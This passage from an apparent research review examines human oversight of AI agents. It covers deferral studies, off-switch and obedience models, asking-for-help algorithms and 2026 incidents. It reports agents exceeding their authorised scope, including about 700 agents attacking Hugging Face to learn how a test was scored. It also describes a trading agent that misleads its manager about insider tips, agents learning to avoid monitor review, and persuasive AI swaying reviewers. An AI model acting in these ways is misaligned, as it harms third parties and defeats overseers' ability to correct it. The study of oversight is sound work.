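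On the questions where GPT-5-mini was least confident, it was right 37.7% of the time, while people were right 28.4% of the time. Across all items, people were right and the AI wrong on 8.9%, which implies that the AI was right and people wrong on about 28%. For every mistake that deferral could correct, it could therefore replace about three correct answers with wrong ones. In Shi and colleagues' data, the ratio was nearly even, so the small gain there needs a further explanation.

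Sonnet's low confidence indicated a human advantage on some tasks but not on others. Shi and colleagues looked at items where at most three of Sonnet's five answers agreed, and counted those that either people or Sonnet got right, but not both. People were right on 33 of 50 such items about cultural knowledge, but on only 11 of 28 reasoning puzzles.

The models could also be consistently wrong. On unsafe household tasks, the rule of following the more confident side missed 39 human corrections because Sonnet gave the same wrong answer all five times. Another approach had a language model read each question and decide who should answer it. In the datasets on deception, unsafe plans and suspicious agents, the tasks closest to catching a misbehaving AI, about 59% of the useful human corrections were caught by neither this approach nor the confidence rule. In the other five datasets, only 3%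 to 4% were missed by both.

DeepMind's AI rater had better conditions for deferral. DeepMind had trained it for a single task and based its confidence on about 33 runs instead of five. The rater was right on about 92% of the sentences it cleared and 60.5% of those it deferred, so its confidence separated reliable verdicts from unreliable ones fairly well. Shi and colleagues fitted each threshold to several datasets together, which is like using one threshold for three makes of mammography machine. Their threshold for Gemini sent only 54 of the 3,163 held-out items to people.

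The dataset most like DeepMind's task contained factual questions that required web searches. On these, people scored 80.4%, and the best rule raised Sonnet's accuracy from 81.2% to 86.2%. But Gemini scored 89.2% alone, and deferring to the same people added at most 0.4 points. The two studies therefore agree more than their headline results make it seem. Deferral can help with factual checks, but the gain depends on the model, and a company can't assume a similar gain when checking for deception or unsafe plans.

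### Help that removes the corrections

The results for AI help are closer. Shi and colleagues tested two kinds. In the first, people saw three candidate answers from Sonnet, in random order, each with a short explanation. In the second, Gemini split the question into steps, filled in those where its confidence was high, and left the rest to the person. The table compares each kind of help with the model that provided it.

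| Help | People right where the model was wrong: alone | With help | Change where the model was right | Overall accuracy with help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate answers (Sonnet) | 36.7% | 20.6% | +7.3 points | 61.7% |
| Steps (Gemini) | 36.2% | 21.8% | +11.5 points | 64.5% |

Overall accuracy was 62.5% without help, so it hardly changed. But the share of all items on which people could correct Sonnet fell from 12.7% to about 7%. A company that measured only its reviewers' average accuracy wouldn't notice that they had become much less able to correct the model.

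One item shows how this can happen. An AI trading agent buys shares after repeated insider tips, then tells its manager that it considered the tips but didn't act on them directly. The dataset labels the message "not deceptive" because it discloses the tips, and three people working alone agreed. Three people saw Sonnet's candidate answers, which included an argument for each verdict. All three called the message deceptive, though they were less confident than the people working alone.

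Listing the right answer among the candidates did not ensure that people chose it. On the deception dataset, when Sonnet's first choice was wrong and another candidate was right, people who picked a listed answer chose the right one only 11% of the time. They didn't know which answer Sonnet preferred, so they can't simply have been following its ranking. The explanation for the wrong answer may have been more persuasive, or the items may have been hard for both people and AI.

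The result on unsafe robot plans is the most worrying for oversight. People working alone failed to reject 10.3% of the detailed unsafe plans. That share rose to 18.8% when they saw candidate answers and 15.1% when they saw the steps. With this help they also got better at approving safe plans, which offsets some of the loss in an accuracy score but doesn't reduce the harm from the unsafe plans they missed.

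Only 11 people rated the robot tasks without help, compared with 21 and 43 in the two assisted groups, so a few unusually careful raters could account for part of the difference in results.

Neither kind of help was evidence-only, the kind that worked at DeepMind. Shi and colleagues call evidence-only help a promising place to start, and also suggest having people record a judgement before they see any advice. None of these studies shows that evidence alone helps people detect deception or unsafe plans, where there may be no web page to quote.

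### Who took part, and on which tasks

Shi and colleagues' comparisons between assisted and unassisted people are not causal, because the researchers ran the conditions as separate studies in July and August 2026 and have no record of random assignment. They also report correcting two data problems. Older unassisted ratings had given some questions about seven votes instead of three, which made people without help look better. On the cultural questions, their software had dropped about a quarter of the unassisted answers because of formatting, which made the step-by-step help look better. Differences of a few points between conditions therefore deserve caution, though falls of 14 to 16 points are harder to explain by the lack of random assignment or by data problems.

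Shi and colleagues kept only datasets on which a screening model scored below 70%. For example, they dropped a test of finding hidden backdoors in code because the model scored 95.8%. This selection suits a study of how people and AI can correct each other, but it means the 12.7% is not an estimate for oversight work in general. On a task where the AI makes few mistakes, people have less to correct and the rule can replace more correct answers with wrong ones.

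Crowd workers are also a poor stand-in for the engineer because they know nothing about the company or the system. She may know about a legal request that neither the agent nor the monitor has seen, so deferral could work better with her than it did here. But Sonnet was wrong on about a third of these items, whereas she would be looking for something far rarer, and people miss more when targets are rare.

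Xu and colleagues came closest to testing deferral to a clearly superior AI, since GPT-5-mini beat the crowd workers by 19 points. But it still got nearly a third of the questions wrong, and specialists would probably have done better than crowd workers on the hardest ones. Shi and colleagues say their experiments don't establish what would happen with superhuman systems. The small gains and the harm from AI answers are reasons to doubt that deferral will work by default, but they don't show that it would fail with expert reviewers and better evidence.

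### When the judge is no better than the model

All these tests needed correct answers, and Jain and colleagues expect those to become harder to collect as AI improves. A company might try to reduce human labelling by having an existing AI judge a new model's answers. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025) prove in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier* that if the AI judge is no more accurate than the model it judges, no method that corrects for the judge's bias can reduce the number of human labels by more than half.

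The correction works as follows. The judge scores a very large number of the model's answers as right or wrong, and people score a small sample of them. The sample shows how far the judge's scores are off on average, and the company subtracts that difference. How many human labels this saves depends on ρ, the correlation between the judge's scores and the true ones. With unlimited scores from the judge, the best possible result is:

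*human labels needed with the judge ÷ human labels needed without it = 1 − ρ²*

Dorner and colleagues show that ρ² is at most one half when the judge is no more accurate than the model. When the two disagree on a yes-or-no question, one of them is wrong, and it is at least as likely to be the judge as the model. The company therefore needs people to check disagreements before it counts them as the model's mistakes.

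If a model answers 90% of yes-or-no questions correctly, a company would need people to label about 1,000 answers to measure that accuracy to within about two percentage points. Adding an AI judge that is also right 90% of the time, and whose errors are independent of the model's, would reduce that to about 610. A judge that is right 80% of the time would reduce it to about 830. In tests on two common benchmarks, Dorner and colleagues found that AI judges reduced human labeling by more than half only when leading models judged much weaker ones.

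Skipping the human labels can even put models in the wrong order. Suppose the judge is right on 80 of 100 yes-or-no questions. One new model is right on those 80 and 5 others, and a second is right on those 80 and 10 others. The judge agrees with the first on 95 questions and with the second on 90, so it gives the worse model the higher score.

The theorem concerns a model's average score, not decisions about single cases, so it doesn't rule out using an AI monitor to choose which commands an engineer sees. But it applies to any substitute for correct labels, including human judgments. If the engineer is no more accurate than the agent, her verdicts can replace at most half of the reliable labels needed to measure the agent's accuracy. The company would have to get the rest from a better source, such as a panel of experts or a record of what each command did.

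## What changes when the overseen AI decides what to refer?

In the tests described so far, researchers decided which cases went to people, even when they used the AI's confidence to do it. An agent working on a long task makes many of these decisions itself. For example, it can ask an engineer whether she wants to delete old logs, or it can delete them without asking, in which case she may never learn that there was a decision to make.

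An overseen AI that decides what to refer could influence who examines its work. Screening has no equivalent, because a tumour cannot influence who examines it. This is one of four conditions that the clinical results depend on and that AI oversight may lack.

### Four conditions behind the clinical results

Screening programmes eventually learn how most cases turned out, through interval cancers and follow-up tests. People overseeing an AI also find out when failures are obvious, for example when a code change breaks a program or someone needs a deleted table the next morning, but they may not when harm is slow or hidden, as with a leaked password. False alarms are also harder to count, because when the engineer blocks a command, usually nobody finds out whether it would have done harm.

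An agent may behave differently because it is monitored, whereas a tumour looks the same whether or not software is searching for it. If the agent's harmful commands are honest mistakes and the monitor's scores play no part in its training, its past commands are a fair guide to future ones. If training rewards the agent for finishing tasks without interruption, commands that the monitor holds for review will become rarer, but harmful ones may not. The same can happen within a single task if the agent sees which commands were held.

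In screening, software supplies the score and the programme's staff choose the threshold. AI oversight matches this if a separate monitor scores the agent's commands and the agent can change neither the score nor the threshold. The match is weaker if the monitor and the agent are copies of one model, because they will tend to share blind spots. If the agent alone decides whether to ask a human, there is no outside score or threshold.

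Finally, each missed cancer does limited harm, unlike the billion-dollar command in the earlier example. AI oversight meets this condition if an agent can only edit files in a test folder, but not if it has full access to a company's live systems.

A company can create some of these conditions by restricting the agent's permissions, keeping backups out of its reach and keeping the monitor's scores out of its training. It has much less control over whether harm comes to light, which depends mostly on the task.

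### Two sources of referrals

With a separate monitor, a harmful command runs unreviewed only if the agent proposes it and the monitor misses it. When the agent refers its own decisions, one mistake can cause both failures. If it wrongly believes that nobody needs the old logs, that belief leads it to propose deleting them and gives it no reason to ask a human first.

But an agent's questions can be valuable because the agent has information the monitor lacks. For example, it may have guessed what the engineer meant by "old", and a monitor that reads only the task and the command can't see that guess. A company can therefore use both signals, and the safest arrangement is to let the agent add commands to the engineer's list but never remove any that the monitor put there.

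Medical researchers have also started to consider self-referral. In *AI-Instigated Human Oversight*, Roy (2026) proposes a clinical AI that checks how uncertain it is, whether a case fits its context, and whether its answer raises ethical problems, then passes doubtful cases to a clinician. Roy describes the design and its mathematics but leaves clinical testing for later, so the paper is not yet evidence that self-referral works.

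### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) analyzes when an agent that aims to help a person should let her stop it. The agent is considering an action and has three options. It can act at once without consulting her, propose the action and wait for her to allow it or switch the agent off, or switch itself off. The action's value to her may be negative, and the result is worth zero if the action doesn't go ahead. She knows the action's value, but the agent is uncertain about it.

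If the human always decides correctly, waiting for her decision is never worse for the agent than acting. She allows good actions, so the agent loses nothing by waiting, and she stops bad ones, so it gets zero instead of a loss. Waiting is strictly better if the agent thinks the action could be either good or bad. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare this to a standard result in decision theory, that free information never has a negative expected value.

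The result changes if the reviewer makes mistakes. Suppose an action is worth +10 with probability 0.9 and −20 with probability 0.1, and the reviewer makes the wrong decision with probability *e*, whether the action is good or bad.

*value of acting = 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 20 = 7*

*value of asking = 0.9 × (1 − e) × 10 − 0.1 × e × 20 = 9 − 11e*

Asking is better only if *e* is below 2 ÷ 11, or about 18%. The table's second column shows the same calculation for an action that turns out badly only 1% of the time.

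| | 10% chance of a bad outcome | 1% chance of a bad outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Act without asking | 7.0 | 9.7 |
| Ask a perfect reviewer | 9.0 | 9.9 |
| Ask a reviewer who errs 10% of the time | 7.9 | 8.9 |
| Error rate above which asking is worse | 18% | 2% |

As agents become more reliable, the reviewer has to become more accurate for asking to remain worthwhile. When bad outcomes are rare, nearly all her mistakes consist of blocking good actions. Even if she stopped every bad action in the second column, blocking more than about 2% of the good ones would make asking worse than acting. A larger possible loss raises this limit. If the bad outcome were worth −500 instead of −20, asking would be better up to an error rate of about 34%.

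These figures assume that asking imposes no burden. If each question imposes a burden of 1, the limit in the first column falls to about 9%. In the second column, asking is then never worthwhile, because even a perfect reviewer adds only 0.2.

The agent also has to rely on its own estimate of the risk. Suppose the true chance of a bad outcome is 10% but the agent puts it at 1%, and the reviewer errs 10% of the time. The agent calculates that it should act, which yields 7 on average, when asking would have yielded 7.9. An overconfident agent therefore skips questions it should have asked, even though its only aim is to help.

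Hadfield-Menell and colleagues model a more helpful reviewer than this one, whose mistakes become rarer as the stakes rise. If the agent's uncertainty follows a normal distribution, its incentive to ask has a simple form:

*incentive to ask = (variance of the agent's estimate × how strongly her approval depends on the action's value) − (size of its average estimate × chance that she overrules it)*

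The first term is large if the agent is uncertain and the human's decisions track what is good for her. The second is the agent's expected loss if the human overruled it at random. In one example, a self-driving car takes a toddler to preschool alone. The car has no uncertainty about what it should do and the toddler's decisions are close to random, so the car shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch. The assumption that people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake may be too generous to real reviewers, since radiologists missed many planted cancers in routine screening.

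Developers can't solve the problem by making an agent as uncertain as possible. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that an agent that is more uncertain than the evidence justifies asks more often but produces less value, and that the loss grows with the number of actions it can choose from.

In the game, the agent's only goal is to do what is good for the person. The game therefore explains why a well-meaning agent might fail to ask, but not how to make an agent with a different goal ask.

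### When each side knows something different

In the original game, the person knows everything the agent knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops this assumption. In one example, a person wants to delete some files, and an AI has code that works properly on only one version of her operating system. She knows which version she has, and the AI knows which version the code is for. All four combinations are equally likely, and the table gives the value of running the code in each.

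| | Code for version 1.0 | Code for version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| She has version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| She has version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the AI always asks the person without describing the code, she should approve only if she has version 2.0, and the average value is 1. The AI can raise the average to 1.75 by running the version 1.0 code immediately, since that code can do little damage, and asking only about the version 2.0 code. So even an AI that wants only to help a perfectly rational person should sometimes act without asking.

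If the AI could tell the engineer which version the code was for, she could make every decision herself and the average would rise to 2. Giving her the relevant facts therefore makes asking more worthwhile and helps her answer correctly. But Garber and colleagues also show that partial measures can have the opposite effect. In some cases the AI's best policy is to ask less when the person knows more, when the AI knows less, or when the two can exchange a limited amount of information.

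They also prove that an AI that knows everything the person knows never needs to ask. This means that a remedy suggested earlier has a drawback. If the company gives the agent the list of records its lawyers want to keep, the agent will make fewer mistakes but have less reason to consult the engineer. If the company wants her to check whether the agent is still doing what it should, it can't rely on the agent's need for information to bring decisions to her.

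Other papers extend the game. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) covers an agent that learns a person's preferences from what she communicates. It concludes that if she sometimes makes mistakes, the agent will leave its off switch alone only if it is uncertain about those preferences. *The Oversight Game* (2025) replaces the single decision with a long series, in which the agent learns from rewards when to act and when to ask. In *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (2026), the person has private knowledge of her preferences and the AI has private knowledge of how good its proposals are. That model treats each decision separately, so it leaves out lasting damage.

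### Obeying a person who makes mistakes

An agent can ask a question and then ignore the answer. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) compares robots that take orders from a person who knows what she wants but sometimes gives the wrong order. One robot follows every order. Another uses all her orders so far to estimate what she values, then does whatever is best by that estimate.

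If the second robot's assumptions about her are correct, it never does worse on average than the obedient one, and it does better if she makes mistakes. Over time it learns to follow her orders only when they are the best ones. The more mistakes she makes, the more it eventually gains by disobeying, although it learns more slowly because her orders reveal less about what she wants. Milli and colleagues prove that the best robot obeys every order only if the person is perfectly rational.

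The robot's assumptions may be wrong, however. In simulations with ten possible actions, Milli and colleagues removed from the robot's model some considerations that mattered to the person. The robot then disobeyed too often and could do worse than one that always obeyed. When they added irrelevant considerations instead, the robot obeyed too often but still did better than the one that always obeyed. An agent that knows about speed and storage but not about legal duties could likewise treat the engineer's refusal to delete logs as a mistake, rather than as evidence that its own model is missing something.

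Milli and colleagues suggest a test for this problem. The robot obeys for a trial period (ten orders in their simulations) and records how often its own estimate, based on a single order, would have led it to disobey that order. With their estimation method, this should almost never happen if the robot's model is good. If it happens often, the robot keeps obeying. The trial improved results when the robot's model was missing considerations and worsened them only slightly otherwise. They conclude that developers should eventually build robots that judge when to obey, but should err towards obedience for now.

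The simulations use a simple formula for what people value, so they can't show how obedient a real agent should be. But they do show a risk in letting a more accurate agent overrule its reviewer. The agent judges the reviewer's accuracy by its own estimate of what she wants, so if that estimate is wrong, it counts her correct decisions as errors.

### Handing over to a mentor

In the models so far, a person approves or rejects what an agent proposes. Another approach is for the agent to let a trusted mentor choose the action. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, describe an idealised agent that does this when it can't rule out that its own plan will go badly. At each step, it works as follows:

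1. It has a list of possible models of the world, each with a probability that it updates as it observes more.
2. It takes the most probable models until together they cover a fixed share of the probability, such as 95%.
3. It judges each plan by the model in that set under which the plan does worst, and chooses the plan with the best worst case.
4. It estimates how well the mentor would do, using one model of the world and one model of the mentor that it draws at random according to their probabilities. If the estimate beats its own plan's worst case by more than a random margin, or if that worst case is zero, the mentor chooses the next action.

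Cohen and Hutter prove that such an agent, if pessimistic enough, will probably never cause an event that has not happened before. Suppose a company has never lost all of a customer's backups. One of the agent's models matches the real world exactly until the backups disappear, and then predicts zero reward forever. Until such a loss happens, the agent's observations fit this model as well as they fit the true one, so a sufficiently pessimistic agent keeps considering it. Under this model, a plan that destroys the backups is worth nothing. The agent will therefore choose another plan or hand over to the mentor, even if its designers never described the disaster or thought of it.

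The chance that the guarantee fails is at most:

*(1 − share of probability considered) ÷ (initial probability of the true model × relative weight of the disaster model)*

In an invented example, the agent starts with a 1% probability on the true model and 0.1% on the disaster model. To reduce the chance of failure to 1%, it would have to consider models covering 99.999% of the probability. An agent that pessimistic would also avoid many harmless novelties, because the proof doesn't distinguish between good and bad events.

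The agent hands over to the mentor less often as it learns. Its most probable models gradually become accurate about the results of its own behaviour, so its worst-case estimate approaches the true value of its plan. Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor. After that, it rarely has reason to think the mentor could do much better, and the probability of handing over falls towards zero. They give no limit on how long this takes.

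The proof assumes that the possibilities the agent considers include the true model of the world and the mentor's way of choosing actions, and that the rewards the agent receives always stay above some positive minimum. Avoiding a disaster altogether also requires a mentor who wouldn't cause it. Above all, nobody can carry out the calculation for a realistic set of models. Cohen and Hutter hope for practical approximations, but the guarantee doesn't automatically apply to those.

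A mentor does the task in the agent's place, whereas the engineer only approves the agent's commands. Cohen and Hutter point out that people may fail to recognise a sequence of actions that leads to disaster, even if they would never carry it out themselves. The engineer might approve the twenty routine-looking commands of a harmful plan, yet do the job safely herself. Handing over the task therefore requires less vigilance from the person but more skill, and it stops being an option when no person can do the agent's work.

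### Asking when a situation is unfamiliar

*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) studies an agent that can ask a mentor what to do when one mistake may be irreparable. The agent's chance of avoiding catastrophe overall is the product of its chances at each step, so an agent that is 99.99% safe at each step has only a 37% chance of getting through 10,000 steps.

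Their first result is that, in general, an agent that asks its mentor about a shrinking share of its decisions is almost certain to cause a catastrophe in the worst case, even if the mentor never would. The agent may learn too little from what the mentor does in one situation to know the right action in others, so it has to keep guessing.

The second result is positive but needs two assumptions. The mentor's behaviour must follow a pattern that an agent could learn by ordinary methods if mistakes were harmless, and an action that the mentor chose in one situation must be nearly as safe in a similar one. The agent follows its best guess about what the mentor would do, but occasionally asks at random to correct its guesses. It also asks whenever the situation is too different from every earlier one in which the mentor chose the action the agent is about to take. Plaut and colleagues prove that,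 under these assumptions, the share of decisions the agent asks about and its extra risk compared with the mentor both fall towards zero.

The share of decisions the agent asks about may fall very slowly. The theorem gives only growth rates, so the following figures ignore constants and only roughly indicate an upper limit. If one number is enough to describe each situation, an agent making a million decisions would ask about roughly 100,000 of them, or 10%. If each situation takes ten numbers to describe, the agent would ask about roughly 720,000, or 72%. Describing a company's computer systems would take far more than ten numbers.

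The agent learns only from what the mentor does, so it never has to find out whether its own actions were safe. This makes the method relevant to AI oversight when outcomes are unknown, but the method depends entirely on having a safe mentor. It also doesn't rely on the agent's judgment of whether it is right. The agent asks the mentor because a situation is unfamiliar, and a separate program could measure that unfamiliarity and force the agent to stop.

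*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends the approach to actions that permanently change what the agent can do later. This setting is closer to that of a real agent that can delete a database. The agent's shortfall compared with its mentor and the number of times it asks for help both grow more slowly than the number of steps. These guarantees hold only for an agent that follows the method. Developers train today's language models differently, so those models have to be tested to find out whether they ask for help.

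### Agents that did not ask

Several reports in 2026 described agents going beyond their assigned tasks. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes limited internal use of a model that the company had trained for long tasks. The model took kinds of unwanted actions that OpenAI's pre-deployment tests had not revealed. OpenAI paused access, then partly restored it after building new tests, giving users more control, and adding a monitor that follows a whole run of actions. Such a monitor has a better chance of detecting a plan whose individual steps all look harmless.

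A more serious case began the same month, when OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity test attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (METR, 2026) describes a coordinated attack lasting several days. Two staff from METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt, a researcher from Redwood Research, spent a total of six days at OpenAI. Greenblatt (2026), a summary with the same title, puts the number of agents at about 1,200. About 700 of them joined the attack, and METR judged that they were mainly trying to learn how the test was scored.

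This behavior doesn't look like that of the well-meaning but overconfident agent in the off-switch game. An agent that pursues a high score has little to gain from asking a person who might say no. About 500 agents did not join the attack, but they did not necessarily tell anyone about it. The investigation was short and took place on OpenAI's premises, so it is weak evidence of how often agents behave this way elsewhere.

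In September, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests*, citing the Wall Street Journal, that OpenAI had dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October after the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. OpenAI found the problem by testing the model from outside, whereas a company that relied on the model to ask before exceeding its scope would have had no protection when it didn't ask.

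### Models that do ask

Other evidence shows that language models can refer decisions to a person, sometimes more often than necessary. In *Act or Escalate?*, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) asked eight models to predict, for example, whether a lender had approved a loan or whether people would call a comment toxic. Each model then chose between acting on its prediction and referring the decision to a person. The prompt stated how accurate a simple rule had been on similar cases. The table gives the stated accuracy at which each model referred half of its decisions.

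| Model | Stated accuracy at which it asks half the time |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 53% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 56% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 81% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 85% |
| GPT-5-nano | 91% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 92% |
| Llama 3.3 70B and Mixtral 8x7B | above 100% |

Half of the models would still usually ask at 90% accuracy, and the last two would do so even at 100%, according to the fitted trend. None of these thresholds is wrong in itself, because the prompts behind these figures didn't specify how serious an error would be. But a company that replaced GPT-5-nano with GPT-5-mini could find that its agent had almost stopped asking, without anyone changing a setting. Neither a model's size nor its family predicted its threshold.

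The models were worse at judging their own accuracy. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju removed the accuracy figure from the prompt and inferred each model's estimate of its own accuracy from how often it asked. The models were overconfident in 201 of 304 combinations of model and type of case (66%). GPT-5-mini's inferred estimate averaged 80%, close to its true accuracy of 78%, but it underestimated its accuracy by as much as 38 percentage points on some loan decisions and overestimated it by as much as 27 points on some toxic comments.

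DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju then told the models that a wrong action carried four times the penalty of asking. By Chow's rule, a model should ask whenever its accuracy is below 75%. GPT-5-mini made the right choice in 64.7% of cases originally, 75.8% with the penalties in the prompt, and 87.1% when it also reasoned longer. Qwen3.5-9B improved from 62.0% to 78.8% with both changes but hardly at all with either alone.

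Further training worked best. After training on worked examples that compared the two costs, Qwen3.5-9B chose correctly in essentially every case, including on a type of decision absent from its training. However, the prompt still gave the prediction's likely accuracy. When the researchers removed that figure, the model made one up and its score fell to about 84%. The training had taught it to weigh the costs properly, but not to recognise when it was wrong. This limits the result because an accuracy figure is usually unavailable when an agent takes on a new task.

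The tests also covered short decisions by models that are small or no longer among the most capable, and avoiding review gave those models no advantage. The results show that developers can train a model to ask under a clear rule, but not whether an agent would follow that rule hours into a difficult task when a refusal would stop it from finishing.

### When the agent argues its case

An agent that asks for approval usually explains its request, and the explanation may influence the answer. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., 2026) found that AI was more persuasive than champion debaters and raised nearly three times as much in real donations as professional canvassers. The study didn't test whether AI could persuade an engineer to approve a harmful command. An engineer can check facts that a donor can't, but she may have less than a minute to review each command.

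In the off-switch calculation with a 10% chance of a bad outcome, asking a reviewer who errs 10% of the time is worth 7.9, compared with 7 for acting alone. Suppose the agent argues equally well for every action, so that the reviewer now approves 60% of the bad ones and still blocks 10% of the good ones. Asking is then worth 0.9 × 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 0.6 × 20 = 6.9, slightly less than acting alone. The company's records would show that a person had approved every bad action that went ahead.
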